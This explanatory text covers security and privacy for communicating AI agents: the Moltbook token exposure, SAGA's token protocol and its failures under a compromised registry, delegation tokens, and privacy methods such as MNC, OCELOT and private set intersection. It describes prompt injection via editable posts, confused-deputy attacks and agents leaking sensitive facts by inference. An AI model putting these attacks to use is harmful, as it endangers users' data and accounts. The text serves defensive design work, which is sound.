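Checking tokens carefully offers little protection if the service stores them insecurely. In January 2026 Moltbook, the social network for AI agents, kept its agents' tokens in a database that anyone on the internet could read. *Hacking Moltbook*, by the cloud security company Wiz, describes how the company's researchers found the problem within minutes of browsing the site. The website's code contained a key to the database. Such a key is harmless if the database restricts which rows a visitor can see, but Moltbook had not set up these restrictions.

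The database exposed 1.5 million tokens, about 35,000 email addresses and 4,060 private conversations between agents. With these tokens, an attacker could have posted and sent messages as any agent on the platform, including the most popular ones, and other agents would have had no way to tell. Some of the private messages contained OpenAI keys in plain text, so the exposure also put accounts at an unrelated company at risk.

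Wiz contacted Moltbook on the evening of 31 January. The first fix, less than two hours later, protected the tokens, but anyone could still edit public posts, which the researchers confirmed by changing one. This write access was arguably more dangerous than the leak, because an attacker could have put prompt injections into posts that thousands of agents would read. Moltbook closed this gap about an hour and a quarter after the first fix.

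Wiz also found that the 1.5 million agents belonged to about 17,000 people, an average of about 88 each. The platform did not limit how many agents a person could register or check whether an "agent" was an AI. The tokens proved that a sender controlled an account but revealed very little about who or what the sender was.

A service can reduce this risk by storing only a hash of each token, a fingerprint from which nobody can recover the original. An attacker who reads the database then gets no usable tokens. This might not have been enough at Moltbook, since an attacker who can also write to the database can replace a stored hash with the hash of a token they made up. Limiting each token to one agent, a short time and a few requests also helps.

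### SAGA, step by step

SAGA, which Syros and colleagues developed at Northeastern University, builds these limits into the contact between agents. It relies on a central registry called the Provider. In the clinic example, it would work as follows:

1. **People register.** The user and someone at the clinic each open an account with the Provider. An outside identity service confirms that they are real people.
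2. **Agents register.** The clinic creates several pairs of keys for its agent, including a batch of one-time keys. It signs the public halves and uploads them, while the private halves stay with the agent. It also uploads a contact policy, which lists who may contact the agent and how many one-time keys each caller may have. The user registers her assistant in the same way.
3. **The assistant asks for contact.** The Provider checks the clinic's policy. If the assistant may make contact, the Provider sends it the address of the clinic's agent and a single one-time key, and reduces the assistant's remaining allowance by one.
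4. **The agents derive a shared key.** They connect directly over TLS, check each other's certificates and signatures, and compute the same secret key.
5. **The clinic's agent issues a token.** It encrypts the token with the shared key and sends it to the assistant.
6. **The assistant sends its message.** It attaches the token to this and every later request, without going back to the Provider until the token runs out.

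The fourth step uses the Diffie-Hellman method, which lets two parties agree on a secret without ever sending it. Suppose the assistant has the secret number x and the clinic's agent has y. Everyone knows a number g and a large prime p. The assistant's public key is g^x mod p and the agent's is g^y mod p. Each raises the other's public key to its own secret number, and both get the same result:

(g^y)^x = (g^x)^y = g^(xy) mod p

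Someone who sees only the two public keys cannot feasibly compute this value. In SAGA, x belongs to a long-term key of the assistant and y to the clinic's one-time key, so the result is specific to this pair of agents and this contact. The token then has the form

token = Encrypt(shared key; nonce, time issued, expiry time, maximum requests, assistant's public key)

The token improves on an ordinary bearer token because it contains a public key. If another agent presents a copy, the clinic's agent sees that the key in the token doesn't match that agent's key and closes the connection.

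### What the security tests cover

Syros and colleagues built the system and tried eight attacks on it:

| What the attacker does | Result |
|---|---|
| Connects without a valid certificate | The TLS connection fails |
| Connects without a one-time key or token | The receiving agent ends the session |
| Uses an expired or used-up token | The receiving agent closes the connection |
| Presents another agent's registration details | The check of the Provider's signature fails |
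| Uses a token meant for another agent | The receiving agent closes the connection |
| Contacts an agent whose policy excludes it | The Provider refuses to send a one-time key |
| Tries to register copies of itself | The identity service finds no human |
| Uses its own valid token for abuse | The attack works until the token runs out |

These tests show that the software enforces its own rules, assuming nobody can break the cryptography, fool the identity service or steal a user's login. They don't cover the content of messages, so a verified agent can still pass on a harmful instruction.

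The paper's claim that SAGA prevents Sybil attacks, in which one party poses as many, is also too strong. It relies on every agent needing a unique registration, but a real person can register many agents. The Provider counts one-time keys separately for each calling agent, so if the clinic's policy gives 10 keys to any agent from a certain company, an employee with 20 agents can collect 200. This could use up the clinic's supply, and nobody else could then make contact until the clinic uploads more.

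### What a thief can do with a token

Suppose the clinic's token allows 10 requests within an hour. After 20 minutes and four requests, an attacker takes over the assistant's computer and copies the token together with the assistant's private keys. The number of requests the attacker can make with this token is at most

min(requests left, request rate × time left)

At one request per second, the attacker could make 2,400 requests in the remaining 40 minutes under the time limit alone, but the request limit allows only six. With a 24-hour token and no request limit, the attacker could make 85,200.

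The attacker's access may outlast the token, because an attacker with the assistant's private keys may be able to ask the Provider for new one-time keys. If the clinic's policy allows the assistant 15 keys and it has used one, the attacker can get 14 more tokens with 10 requests each, for a total of 146 requests. A token's lifetime therefore limits only the use of that token, and the allowance of one-time keys limits what a hijacked agent can do before someone notices. Neither limits how much data a single request can carry, so one message could contain a complete medical record.

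Once the clinic notices, it can block the assistant in its contact policy, and the Provider will issue no more keys. The paper also treats the block as ending the current token, but the checks it describes for each request cover only the token's owner, expiry and request count. A developer should make sure that blocking an agent also deletes its token.

Shorter limits cost time. For m requests with Q requests per token, the extra time is

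(round trip to the Provider + 7 ms) × m/Q, with m/Q rounded up

The 7 ms is for the cryptography. In a test with the agents in Asia and Europe and the Provider on the US West Coast, each new token took about 165 ms. For 100 requests this gives:

| Requests per token | Extra time for 100 requests | Most requests with one stolen token |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 16.5 s | 1 |
| 10 | 1.65 s | 10 |
| 100 | 0.17 s | 100 |

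The delay was small compared with the time the language models took. It added 0.3% to a calendar task of about 51 seconds and 0.6% to an email task of about 28 seconds, although the paper gives the 0.6% figure for the calendar task. If a faster model finished in five seconds, the same delay would add about 3%. A limit of 10 requests seems reasonable for an appointment that needs only a few messages.

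### When an attacker controls the registry

SAGA assumes that the Provider follows the rules. In *Attacks and Mitigations for Distributed Governance of Agentic AI under Byzantine Adversaries*, Laws, Oprea and Nita-Rotaru (2026), two of whom had also worked on SAGA, examined what happens if an attacker controls part of the Provider. They found that a compromised Provider can admit users without checking that they are real people, hand out extra one-time keys, ignore a request to shut down an agent, and steal email addresses and passwords.

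SAGA's Provider should not be able to read the agents' messages, because they don't pass through it. It also should not be able to pose as the clinic, because the clinic signs its own keys and an outside authority certifies the clinic's signature. But the SAGA prototype ran that certificate authority as part of the Provider. A real deployment should separate the two, because otherwise anyone who took over the Provider could also issue false certificates.

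Laws and colleagues tested several remedies. The strongest runs copies of the Provider on several machines, which act only if enough of them agree. It prevents all the attacks they found but handles the most common requests at only about 1% of ordinary SAGA's rate. Monitoring the Provider's logs keeps about 95% of the original capacity, and having agents send the Provider test requests keeps about 85%. These two methods detect misconduct only after it has begun, when the attacker may already have copied the passwords. They also propose a mixed system that uses the strongest protection only for agents with far-reaching permissions.

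### Credentials that reveal only one fact

Some designs avoid a central registry. The World Wide Web Consortium (W3C), a web standards body, has defined decentralised identifiers, which owners can create without asking a central authority. Each identifier leads to a document containing the owner's public keys. Other systems, such as ERC-8004, record agents' identities on a blockchain. An identifier alone proves little, since anyone can create thousands.

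A verifiable credential, another W3C standard, is a statement about the owner that an issuer signs and the holder keeps. For example, a medical regulator could certify that a clinic has a licence, and the user's assistant could check the regulator's signature without contacting the regulator.

Credentials also make it possible to prove one fact without revealing others. Suppose the user's employer wants proof that she had an appointment on Tuesday. The clinic gives her a credential with her name, the date, the times and the reason for the visit. With SD-JWT, an internet standard for selective disclosure, this works as follows:

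1. The clinic combines each fact with a different random value, computes a hash of each combination and signs the list of hashes.
2. The assistant gives the employer's agent the signed list, but only the facts and random values for her name, the date and the times.
3. The employer's agent computes the hashes of these three facts and checks that they are in the list.

The hash of the reason stays in the list but does not reveal the reason. If the hash had been computed without the random value, the employer could hash every common diagnosis and see which one matched.

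The signature still shows which clinic she visited, because the employer's agent needs the clinic's public key to check it. Knowing the clinic can be as revealing as knowing the reason. A hospital group or a national health service could sign the credential instead.

A draft at the IETF, an internet standards body, applies the same method to agent cards, so that an agent can reveal certain skills or addresses only to certain callers. A2A itself has a simpler version, with a public card for everyone and an extended card for callers who have logged in.

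### Acting on someone else's authority

After the booking, the clinic's agent may ask the insurer's agent whether the user's policy covers the visit. The request has now made two hops, from the assistant to the clinic and then to the insurer, and the designer has to decide whose token the insurer's agent should receive.

If the clinic's agent forwards the user's full token, every agent along the way can use it for other purposes. If the clinic's agent sends its own token instead, the insurer knows which clinic is asking but not which patient authorised the question. Engineers at Eon, a cloud data company, ran into this problem when they moved parts of their assistant behind A2A. Their account, the Agentic AI Foundation's *What We Learned Putting A2A Into Production*, reports that A2A did not carry the identity of the person asking. Despite this and other problems in production, they would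 choose A2A again.

Losing the user's identity makes the confused deputy attack possible. The clinic's agent needs access to every patient's appointments, so its token permits it to read them all. An attacker could log in as an ordinary patient and ask the agent to move "my" appointment while giving another patient's insurance number. The agent then queries the patient database with its own token. The database should also check the logged-in patient's authority, but it checks only the agent's, so it returns the other patient's details.

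A delegation token records both who sent a message and on whose authority. In OAuth's version, called token exchange, the clinic's agent presents the user's token to an authorisation server and receives a new one for the next service. The new token names the user and the agent acting for her, and the server can leave out any permission that the next step doesn't need. The agent has to contact the authorisation server at every hop.

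Researchers at Google published a method in 2014 that avoids this. Their tokens, called macaroons, let any holder add restrictions but not remove them. Suppose the insurer has given the user's assistant a token for her insurance policy. The assistant limits it to questions about coverage before giving it to the clinic's agent, which adds an expiry time:

c0 = H(K, "policy 4711"), computed by the insurer

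c1 = H(c0, "coverage questions only"), computed by the assistant

c2 = H(c1, "expires at 14:35"), computed by the clinic's agent

K is a secret that only the insurer knows, and H is a keyed hash function, which nobody can run backwards. Each agent passes on the text of the restrictions but only the latest code. The clinic's agent never sees c0, so it can't compute a valid code that leaves out the assistant's restriction. The insurer recomputes the chain from K, checks that the last code matches the one it received, and checks that the request meets every restriction.

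If the clinic's database required such a token from the patient, the attacker's token would cover only the attacker's own appointments. An agent can still misuse whatever the narrowed token permits. Someone also has to turn "book me an appointment" into precise restrictions. Syros and colleagues describe a proposal by South and colleagues in which software translates the user's instructions into a structured list of permissions for review. In 2025, Syros and colleagues knew of no evaluated implementation.

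In 1996, Blaze, Feigenbaum and Lacy introduced credentials that link a public key directly to permitted actions. Certificates at the time mostly linked a key to a name, and each application had to work out what the person with that name was allowed to do. Their program, PolicyMaker, also lets an application's policy trust another party on some matters only, so a clinic could rely on an insurer to confirm who has insurance but not who is a doctor. SAGA's contact policy is closer to the older, name-based approach, because it controls who may contact an agent and how often, but not for what purpose.

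### Choosing a signature scheme after December 2026

All these methods depend on cryptography that attackers can't break. On 5 December 2026, Anthropic (2026) and OpenAI announced that they had separately found mathematical weaknesses in some of the cryptography that protects the internet. They described no immediate threat to the public and did not name the algorithms. The weaknesses do not affect the post-quantum standards from NIST, the US standards institute, because those standards rely on different mathematics. Both companies plan to move their systems to these standards by mid-2027. Three days before the announcement, in Anthropic's *Joint statement on transition to post-quantum cryptography* (2026), they and six other technology companies urged everyone to switch as soon as possible.

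A deployer can't tell from the announcement whether the weaknesses affect the elliptic-curve keys that SAGA and many other systems use. A NIST standard such as ML-DSA makes sense for a new system, even though its signatures are at least 2,420 bytes, compared with 64 for a common elliptic-curve scheme. The label "post-quantum" alone doesn't show that a scheme is secure. In July 2026, Anthropic's *Discovering cryptographic weaknesses with Claude* (2026) reported an attack that significantly weakens HAWK, a post-quantum signature scheme that no production system used.

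A2A allows several signatures on one card, so the clinic can add a new signature and keep the old one for clients that haven't switched. But the protocol recommends only that clients check at least one. An attacker who learns to forge the old kind can publish a false card with just that signature, and any client that accepts the old signature without also requiring the new one will accept the card.

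## Sending only what the receiver's task needs

After the user's assistant has verified her employer's calendar agent, the assistant still has to decide what to write to it. A language model that writes freely may include details of her treatment along with the date, start time and end time that the calendar agent needs.

### Why privacy prompts and redaction fail

The simplest defence is an instruction not to overshare. Most current models given this instruction rarely name a secret, but a reader can still infer it from their messages. Huang, Fu and colleagues (2026) tested this in *InferPriv* with invented users whose records pointed to one sensitive fact, such as diabetes, pregnancy or debt. Five models answered routine messages about hotels, meals and travel, none of which required the fact. Another model read each reply and guessed what was private about the sender. The researchers sampled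 five replies per case and counted a leak if any of them led to a correct first guess. They then subtracted the rate of correct guesses for the same users without the sensitive records from the leak rate.

| Model, told not to overshare | Named the fact | Let the reader infer it |
|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.8 Flash | 0.0% | 13.0% |
| Claude Sonnet 5.5 | 0.9% | 14.6% |
| GPT-6.1 Sol | 0.0% | 21.0% |
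| DeepSeek V4.1 Flash | 2.9% | 23.9% |
| Muse Spark 1.3 | 14.7% | 33.4% |

Many of the clues came from requests that the models added to be helpful. For a user with diabetes, a model might ask the hotel for a low-sugar breakfast and a refrigerator for medical supplies. It could instead ask whether the room has a refrigerator without saying why. Longer reasoning didn't solve the problem. GPT-6.1 Sol's rate was 24.8% at low effort and 23.9% at high effort.

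Redaction, which deletes sensitive words, fails for a similar reason. When Huang and colleagues removed the name of the condition from the records, GPT-6.1 Sol's rate fell only from 21.0% to 20.6%. A record that lists insulin and glucose monitors points to diabetes even without the word. Xu, Fan and colleagues (2026) point out in *MNC* that deleting "medical" from a scheduling message can leave a pattern of absences that reveals the reason. A run of Tuesday absences would be one such pattern.

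Software that checks messages for disclosures can miss these leaks too. He, Hou and colleagues (2026), in *Indistinguishable Agents*, ran a shopping agent on Qwen3-8B, a small open-weight model, in pairs of simulated worlds that differed only in the user's private life. An observer saw everything the merchant saw and had to say which of the two worlds it came from. The observer's advantage is

|2 × share of correct answers − 1|

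so 0 means pure guessing and 1 means always right. It was 0.56 with ordinary instructions and 0.62 with privacy instructions. Among runs with privacy instructions that a judge model had passed as clean, the advantage was still 0.29, which means that the observer was right about 65% of the time. In one case the user had described a spouse's gender transition, and the agent told the shop's assistant that the customer "is going through a personal transition".

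He and colleagues then trained the agent to act the same way in both worlds. On tasks that required a conversation with the shop's assistant, the observer's advantage fell from 0.81 to 0.03, and task success rose from 58.6% to 83.8%. Penalising only explicit mentions worked much less well, because the leak ended only once the agent stopped answering the shop's assistant. The method looks promising for developers who can train the model themselves, but a company that rents a closed model usually can't train it this way.

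### How MNC chooses a message

A deployer can also limit what the model is able to send. Xu and colleagues propose a protocol, Minimum-Necessary Communication (MNC), that restricts the sender to a list of possible messages that the application generates. The protocol picks the least revealing message that is sufficient for the task, then attaches conditions on how that message may be handled afterwards.

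The conditions form a contract with six parts, c = (p, r, F, ℓ, φ, μ). For the message that asks the employer's calendar agent to block the user's absence, the contract could look like this:

| Part | Setting |
|---|---|
| p, purpose | Block an absence |
| r, recipient | The employer's calendar agent |
| F, permitted fields | Date, start, end |
| ℓ, lifetime | Until Tuesday at 16:00 |
| φ, permitted onward destinations | The employer's calendar |
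| μ, may the agent store it in its memory? | No |

The application then generates a set of candidate messages, D. For each candidate d, one check tests whether it fits the contract and another whether the receiver could do its job with it. Among the candidates that pass both, MNC selects

d* = the d in D with the lowest R(d; H, Z)

where R is the estimated risk that d reveals the secret, H is the history of earlier messages and Z is what the receiver knows anyway. The risk estimate can come from fixed rules or from a trained model. The scores below are invented:

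| Candidate | Fits the contract | Sufficient | Risk |
|---|---|---|---|
| Away Tuesday 14:00–16:00 for a scan | no | yes | 0.90 |
| Away Tuesday 14:00–16:00, private appointment | no | yes | 0.35 |
| Away Tuesday 14:00–16:00 | yes | yes | 0.10 |
| Away all day Tuesday | yes | depends on the check | 0.06 |
| Away at some point on Tuesday | yes | no | 0.05 |

MNC sends the plain two-hour absence if the sufficiency check rejects a full day. If the check tests only whether the entry covers the appointment, MNC sends the full day instead because it reveals slightly less, and the user loses a day's leave. "Minimum necessary" therefore depends on how the developer defines success.

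The calendar games of Zou and colleagues show that withholding the wrong facts can make coordination worse. When some appointments were more disruptive to move than others, GPT-5.4 Mini, which seldom mentioned how disruptive its own were to move, caused 1.49 points of avoidable disruption per game, compared with 0.24 to 0.59 for the other six models. But Llama 4 Maverick caused the least avoidable disruption while revealing even less about its calendar than GPT-5.4 Mini did. Good coordination seems to depend more on which facts an agent shares than on how many.

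After MNC has selected a message, a reference monitor enforces the contract. This is ordinary program code, outside the language model, that checks every operation against a policy. It compares each delivery, forwarding, log entry and memory access with the contract. If an agent builds a new message from the old one, the new contract can be stricter but never looser:

F′ ⊆ F, φ′ ⊆ φ, ℓ′ ≤ ℓ, μ′ ≤ μ

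An agent that receives the two-hour absence can't turn it into a permanent record by copying it into a summary, as long as the summary passes through the monitor.

### What MNC achieved in tests

Xu and colleagues measure privacy by excess inference leakage, the amount that the internal messages add to what an attacker could work out anyway:

excess leakage = accuracy with the public output and internal messages − accuracy with the public output alone

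Suppose a colleague guesses the reason for the absence correctly 40% of the time from the calendar entry alone, and 70% of the time after also reading the agents' messages. The excess is 0.30. This measure isolates what a messaging rule can change, but it can make a system look safer than it is, because the excess is zero if the calendar entry already reveals the reason.

In the main test, they ran 200 scenarios from MAGPIE, the negotiation benchmark, on each of three models, for 600 runs per policy. They tested each policy against five different attackers and reported the results for the most successful one.

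| Policy | Task success | Excess leakage |
|---|---|---|
| Share everything | 0.373 | 0.326 |
| Reference monitor without MNC | 0.402 | 0.246 |
| Rewrite messages, no conditions attached | 0.325 | 0.063 |
| Send only a fixed receipt | 0.528 | 0.035 |
| MNC | 0.567 | 0.035 |
| MNC with a budget | 0.473 | 0.026 |
| MNC with a budget and a broker | 0.378 | 0.017 |

MNC cut excess leakage by almost 90% compared with sharing everything, but so did a plain receipt, a short message that gives only the result. Most of the privacy gain on first delivery therefore comes from short messages in a fixed form, which a developer can use without the rest of the protocol.

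Agents also completed more tasks when they received less information, which is more surprising. This may be because small models lose track in long conversations, and MNC used 23% fewer tokens (the word pieces that models process) than unrestricted sharing. The three models tested were Llama 3 8B, Mistral 7B and Qwen2.5 7B, all small and old by 2026 standards. A frontier model would probably gain less from shorter messages. The success rates are also hard to compare with the original MAGPIE results, in which agents rarely reached agreement.

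MNC's advantage over a receipt is clearer after delivery. In a separate test, the researchers kept each message's text the same and varied only the enforcement. They tried to forward the messages, copy them to an outside log, store them permanently or retrieve them after they had expired. These forbidden uses succeeded 99.9% of the time with rewriting alone but only 0.4% of the time with MNC, and 99.6% of the legitimate messages still arrived with MNC. The reference monitor without MNC's message selection allowed 0.8% of the forbidden uses, so nearly all of this protection comes from having a monitor.

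The monitor can enforce the contract only inside the organisation that runs it. In the appointment example, the employer runs the calendar agent, so the user's assistant can attach "do not forward" to its message, but only the employer's software can enforce it. Between organisations, the contract is therefore closer to a request unless both sides run compatible monitors.

Someone also has to write the candidate generator, the sufficiency check and the risk rules for every type of message. This is manageable for calendar bookings but much harder for an open-ended negotiation. General rules also may not suit a particular user. In *Personalizing Agent Privacy Decisions via Logical Entailment*, Flemings, Yi and colleagues (2026) found that prompting models with general privacy norms fails to capture what individual users want. For example, one patient may prefer that her employer know about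 her treatment, while another would rather lose the day's leave than disclose it.

Developers who use MNC should let code fill in the final message. In 50 live scenarios from AgentLeak, agents that wrote the permitted content in their own words leaked nothing the detector could find, but completed only 64% of the tasks because they made formatting mistakes and miscopied values. When a program assembled the message from the same permitted fields, all 50 tasks succeeded.

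### A budget for repeated messages

One two-hour absence reveals little, but six on consecutive Tuesdays may reveal a lot. A rule that judges each message separately will approve all six. The second version of MNC therefore keeps a running account. If r(H) is the estimated risk from all messages so far, sending d costs

ΔR(d) = max{0, r(H with d added) − r(H)}

MNC rejects a message if its cost exceeds a limit ε, or if the sum of all costs would exceed the budget B.

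Suppose the estimated risk after each Tuesday is 0.04, 0.09, 0.19, 0.34, 0.50 and 0.62. Each report uses up as much of the budget as it adds to the risk: 0.04, 0.05, 0.10, 0.15, 0.16 and 0.12. With B = 0.2 the assistant can report three absences, and with B = 0.5 it can report five. After that, it has to find a less revealing message or ask the user, because she can hardly be absent without telling anyone. In this example the budget mainly serves as an alarm. It would be more useful if the assistant ran the calculation before the first appointment, when the user could still ask for different times.

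Xu and colleagues tested five budgets, again with 600 runs each. An agent abstained when it found no acceptable message.

| Budget B | Task success | Excess leakage | Abstained | Average spent |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 0.421 | 0.012 | 24.6% | 0.084 |
| 0.2 | 0.492 | 0.021 | 17.1% | 0.163 |
| 0.5 | 0.548 | 0.035 | 9.4% | 0.331 |
| 1.0 | 0.567 | 0.048 | 5.2% | 0.507 |
| 2.0 | 0.565 | 0.062 | 4.7% | 0.563 |

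They recommend 0.5 as a balance. Above 1.0, a larger budget increased leakage without helping the task.

These results support budgets less strongly than they first appear to. In the main test, MNC without any budget had a task success of 0.567 and a leakage of 0.035, making it as private as B = 0.5 and as successful as B = 1.0. Budgets should matter more over months of contact between the same agents, which a single negotiation doesn't test. In a separate test with repeated scheduling, taking earlier messages into account reduced cumulative leakage.

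### OCELOT's budget in bits

MNC's budget has no natural unit, so a developer can't tell what B = 0.5 means without running tests. Xie and Li (2026), in *OCELOT*, measure leakage in bits, based on how much a message improves the attacker's best guess:

leakage = log₂(probability of the best guess after the message / probability of the best guess before it)

If an employer considers eight reasons for an absence equally likely, their best guess has a 1/8 chance of being right. If a message raises the probability of one reason to 1/2, a fourfold increase, it has leaked log₂(4) = 2 bits.

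OCELOT edits the agent's draft instead of choosing from finished messages. The process has four steps:

1. A small language model on the user's side divides the draft into pieces. It labels each piece with the private field it touches and whether this recipient needs it.
2. For each piece, the model proposes to keep it, make it less precise, replace it with a standard phrase, black it out or drop it.
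3. A verifier made of ordinary code checks the labels against written rules and looks up the cost of each choice. It multiplies the total by a factor for the recipient, for example 1 for a service that the task requires, 2 for a recipient that may be curious and 4 for a hostile one.
4. If the message fits within the remaining budget, the verifier releases it and records the cost. Otherwise it tries a less revealing version.

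Xie and Li illustrate this with a flight booking and a budget of 4 bits. The airline needs the passenger's name, at 1.2 bits, and date of birth, at 1.4 bits. With a factor of 1, the total is 2.6 bits, so the message is sent. Sending the same facts to a flight-search site with a factor of 2 would count as 5.2 bits, which is over the budget.

This design stays within its budget even if the language model is wrong or hijacked. If the model leaves a piece unlabelled, the verifier deducts the maximum amount from the budget and normally allows the piece only to be blacked out or dropped. When the researchers switched off this default, leakage on their main benchmark rose from 0.31 to 2.18 bits, and 14.3% of runs went over budget.

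With the default in place, OCELOT completed 91.3% of the benchmark's tasks. CaMeL, a system that either passes a field on in full or blocks it, leaked 0.52 bits and completed 62.3%. On 200 hand-labelled recorded runs, OCELOT leaked 0.61 bits and completed 85.4%. The checks added about 18% to the running time.

OCELOT never exceeded its budget in 22,585 runs, but this only confirms that the verifier adds up its leakage estimates correctly. OCELOT's privacy depends on whether those estimates are accurate. Xie and Li produced them with two attacker models and then tested them with two stronger ones. In 7.9% of cases, the stronger attackers learned more than the verifier had estimated, by an average of 0.06 bits. Recipients who pool what they receive are a greater danger, even though a single budget covers all of them. One recipient alone recovered the secret in 1.2% of cases, and eight working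 together did so in 11.9%.

The budget also has to reflect how much information the secret holds. A secret with two equally likely values, such as whether someone is pregnant, holds one bit, so a 4-bit budget would let the agent reveal it completely. Measuring only the probability of the best guess can also miss a leak. Suppose 5% of employees are in medical treatment, and a pattern of absences raises the probability for one of them to 50%. The best guess was "not in treatment", at 95%, and now both answers are at 50%. The formula gives log₂(0.50/0.95) = −0.93 bits, so it counts no leak, although the probability that the employee is in treatment has grown tenfold. By default, OCELOT treats all values as equally likely beforehand. The same evidence would then raise "in treatment" from 50% to 95% and count as 0.93 bits, so this assumption is safer here even though it is less realistic.

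Like MNC, OCELOT needs people to write its rules. Experts draft them for each type of task, test them on at least 100 realistic runs and then try to get around them. OCELOT suits agents that write varied messages to many recipients. MNC is simpler for a few routine exchanges, and it also controls what happens after delivery.

### Filtering sentence by sentence

A trained classifier can replace some hand-written rules. *MIN-Trust* (2026) describes a filter that classifies each sentence of an outgoing message as essential, private or context. It keeps essential sentences unchanged and removes private ones. It replaces context sentences with a summary, a hash or a reference that the receiver can follow up, depending on how sensitive they are. The classifier is DeBERTa, a small language model, trained on 5,000 human-labelled messages between agents.

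The filter cut the share of interactions with a leak from 38.5% to 12.4%, and task success fell from 82.3% to 76.8%. Removing everything potentially sensitive reduced leaks to 3.2% but task success to 58.6%. (A separate rule in *MIN-Trust* adjusts the checks to how far agents trust each other.)

These leak rates would not include indirect clues, such as a low-sugar breakfast or repeated Tuesday absences, because the researchers searched only for names, number formats and the invented secrets they had planted. A sentence filter also can't detect when several harmless sentences together reveal a secret. It is a reasonable first layer where messages are too varied for fixed candidates, but its classifier needs new training data for each field of work.

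### When no message is safe

Sometimes the receiver's task depends on the secret. Suppose the employer offers extra paid leave for certain illnesses. Its agent has to know whether the user qualifies, which depends on her diagnosis. If her assistant just answers "yes", the employer's agent has no proof, but sending the evidence would reveal more than whether she qualifies.

MNC can hand such a case to a trusted broker, a separate service that receives the private data, does the calculation and returns only the permitted result. Here the broker would read the medical record and the employer's list of illnesses, then return "qualifies". Xu and colleagues tested this on 400 cases whose task required evidence based on private data.

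| Policy | Tasks completed | Exposed forbidden data |
|---|---|---|
| Share everything | 86.5% | 58.4% |
| MNC | 68.4% | 4.2% |
| MNC with a budget | 64.1% | 2.9% |
| MNC with a budget and a broker | 80.4% | 1.6% |

The system sent 41.6% of the cases to the broker and recovered most of the lost task success. But in the main MAGPIE test, adding the broker lowered task success from 0.473 to 0.378. In 293 of the 600 runs, the agents received a correct result but failed to work it into their plans. A broker seems to work best when its answer can be entered in a form, such as a yes or no on a leave request, and worst during a negotiation.

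The broker also has access to all the data, so the employer and the patient both have to trust whoever runs it. An attacker who takes over the broker gets the data of all its users.

### Encryption that doesn't depend on the agent

Karthikeyan, Guo and colleagues (2025) assume in *AgentCrypt* that the agent will make mistakes, so they put the protection into encryption software around it. Their system has three levels. At Level 1, agents exchange plain text, which is suitable only for public information.

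At Level 2, the software encrypts each item from a database before the agent receives it. Only people with the right role have the key. In the paper's example, an HR agent tells an assistant agent to disclose Aron's salary to Alice, who is Aron's manager. The HR agent confuses Aron with Aaron, so the assistant agent fetches Aaron's salary. Aaron has a different manager, so Alice can't decrypt the text she receives, and Aaron's salary stays private. Agents that pass the message along can't read it either.

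Level 3 allows the agent to calculate with private data. The software then encrypts the result so that only people who may read every input can read it:

readers(result) = readers(input 1) ∩ readers(input 2) ∩ …

This rule blocks queries that would reveal restricted data indirectly. Suppose Alice may see her own salary and Bob's, but not Charlie's. She submits a query that returns her own salary if Charlie earns more than 100,000, and Bob's otherwise. Knowing which one she received would tell her whether Charlie earns more than 100,000. Because the result depends on Charlie's salary, the software encrypts the result so that Alice can't read it.

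In 914 test scenarios, no private data reached anyone without permission, and the agents gave the right answer in 84% of them. Based on the paper's breakdown, the agents were right about 96% of the time in tests of ordinary mistakes and 63% of the time in the categories the researchers class as attacks. The perfect privacy score follows from the design, provided someone has tagged every private item correctly beforehand. The system stops with an error if a tag is missing, but not if a tag is wrong.

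The strict rule for results would make scheduling impossible, because a list of times when both the user and the clinic are free depends on both calendars, and only someone with access to both could read it. AgentCrypt can relax the rule for approved functions, such as an average over a whole department, each with its own list of permitted readers. Finding common free times could be one of these functions. Some program would still have to read both calendars, unless it calculated on encrypted data, which is optional and much slower.

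### Comparing two calendars without showing them

Private set intersection lets two parties find the items their lists have in common without using a broker or revealing the rest. NIST's *Private Set Intersection (PSI) and other Private Set Operations (PSO)* gives the example of two people who want to know which contacts they share. The same method works for finding times when both are free.

Suppose the user is free on Monday at 10:00, Tuesday at 14:30 and Thursday at 16:00. The clinic has openings on Tuesday at 14:30, Wednesday at 11:00 and Thursday at 16:00. Simply exchanging hashes would not protect these times, because either side could hash every possible appointment and compare. One of the oldest solutions uses the same mathematics as the Diffie-Hellman key exchange:

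1. Both agents turn each time into a number h by a public method.
2. The assistant picks a secret number a, computes h^a mod p for each of its times and sends the results.
3. The clinic's agent picks a secret b. It raises the assistant's numbers to the power b and returns them in the same order. It also sends h^b mod p for its own times, in random order.
4. The assistant raises the clinic's numbers to the power a. Both lists now contain values of h^(ab) mod p, and equal values mean equal times.

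Here is the calculation with p = 23, a = 3 and b = 6. Real systems use numbers hundreds of digits long, or elliptic curves.

| Time | h | Sent by the assistant, h³ | Sent by the clinic, h⁶ | After both secrets, h¹⁸ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Monday 10:00 | 2 | 8 | – | 13 |
| Tuesday 14:30 | 3 | 4 | 16 | 2 |
| Wednesday 11:00 | 9 | – | 3 | 4 |
| Thursday 16:00 | 13 | 12 | 6 | 9 |

The assistant gets 13, 2 and 9 for its own times and 2, 4 and 9 for the clinic's. The values 2 and 9 match, so Tuesday and Thursday work for both. The 4 belongs to another opening at the clinic, but the assistant can't tell which because it doesn't know b. Until the assistant tells the clinic's agent which appointment the user wants, that agent learns only that she offered three possible times.

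This version relies on the same assumptions as ordinary Diffie-Hellman, so it is not secure against quantum computers. It also assumes that both sides follow the protocol. With three or more parties, the calculation usually becomes much slower. *Delegated multi-party private set intersections from extendable output functions* proposes speeding it up by giving the work to a server, which must not collude with any participant. This brings back a broker, but the parties don't have to trust it as much as a service that reads the data.

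The software that agents use may not include this function yet. LF Decentralized Trust Labs' *ap3 protocol* proposes adding it to A2A as an extension. The project's software, *AP3 SDK*, already includes private set intersection, with an example that checks names against a sanctions list. But its proof fields hold test placeholders, so an agent can't use them to show the other side that it did the calculation correctly.

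### What the answer still reveals

Private set intersection hides the inputs, but the result still reveals something about them. In the example, the assistant learns that the clinic has openings on Tuesday and Thursday. It also learns that the clinic has none on Monday at 10:00, because the assistant offered that time and found no match. NIST therefore limits the privacy guarantee to what a party can't work out from its own input and the result.

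A dishonest agent can exploit this by claiming to be free all week. Every opening at the clinic then matches, so the agent learns them all. The clinic can limit how many times and how often a caller may submit a list. It can also require the caller to commit to its list cryptographically, which prevents the caller from using a different list in each round but doesn't prove that the list is true.

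The agents could also ask for less, since an appointment requires only one common time and the example produced two. A variant that returned only the earliest match would reveal Tuesday but not Thursday. It would also show that no earlier time on the assistant's list suited the clinic. For other tasks, a count may be enough, such as when a hospital wants to know how many of its patients are also in a research study.

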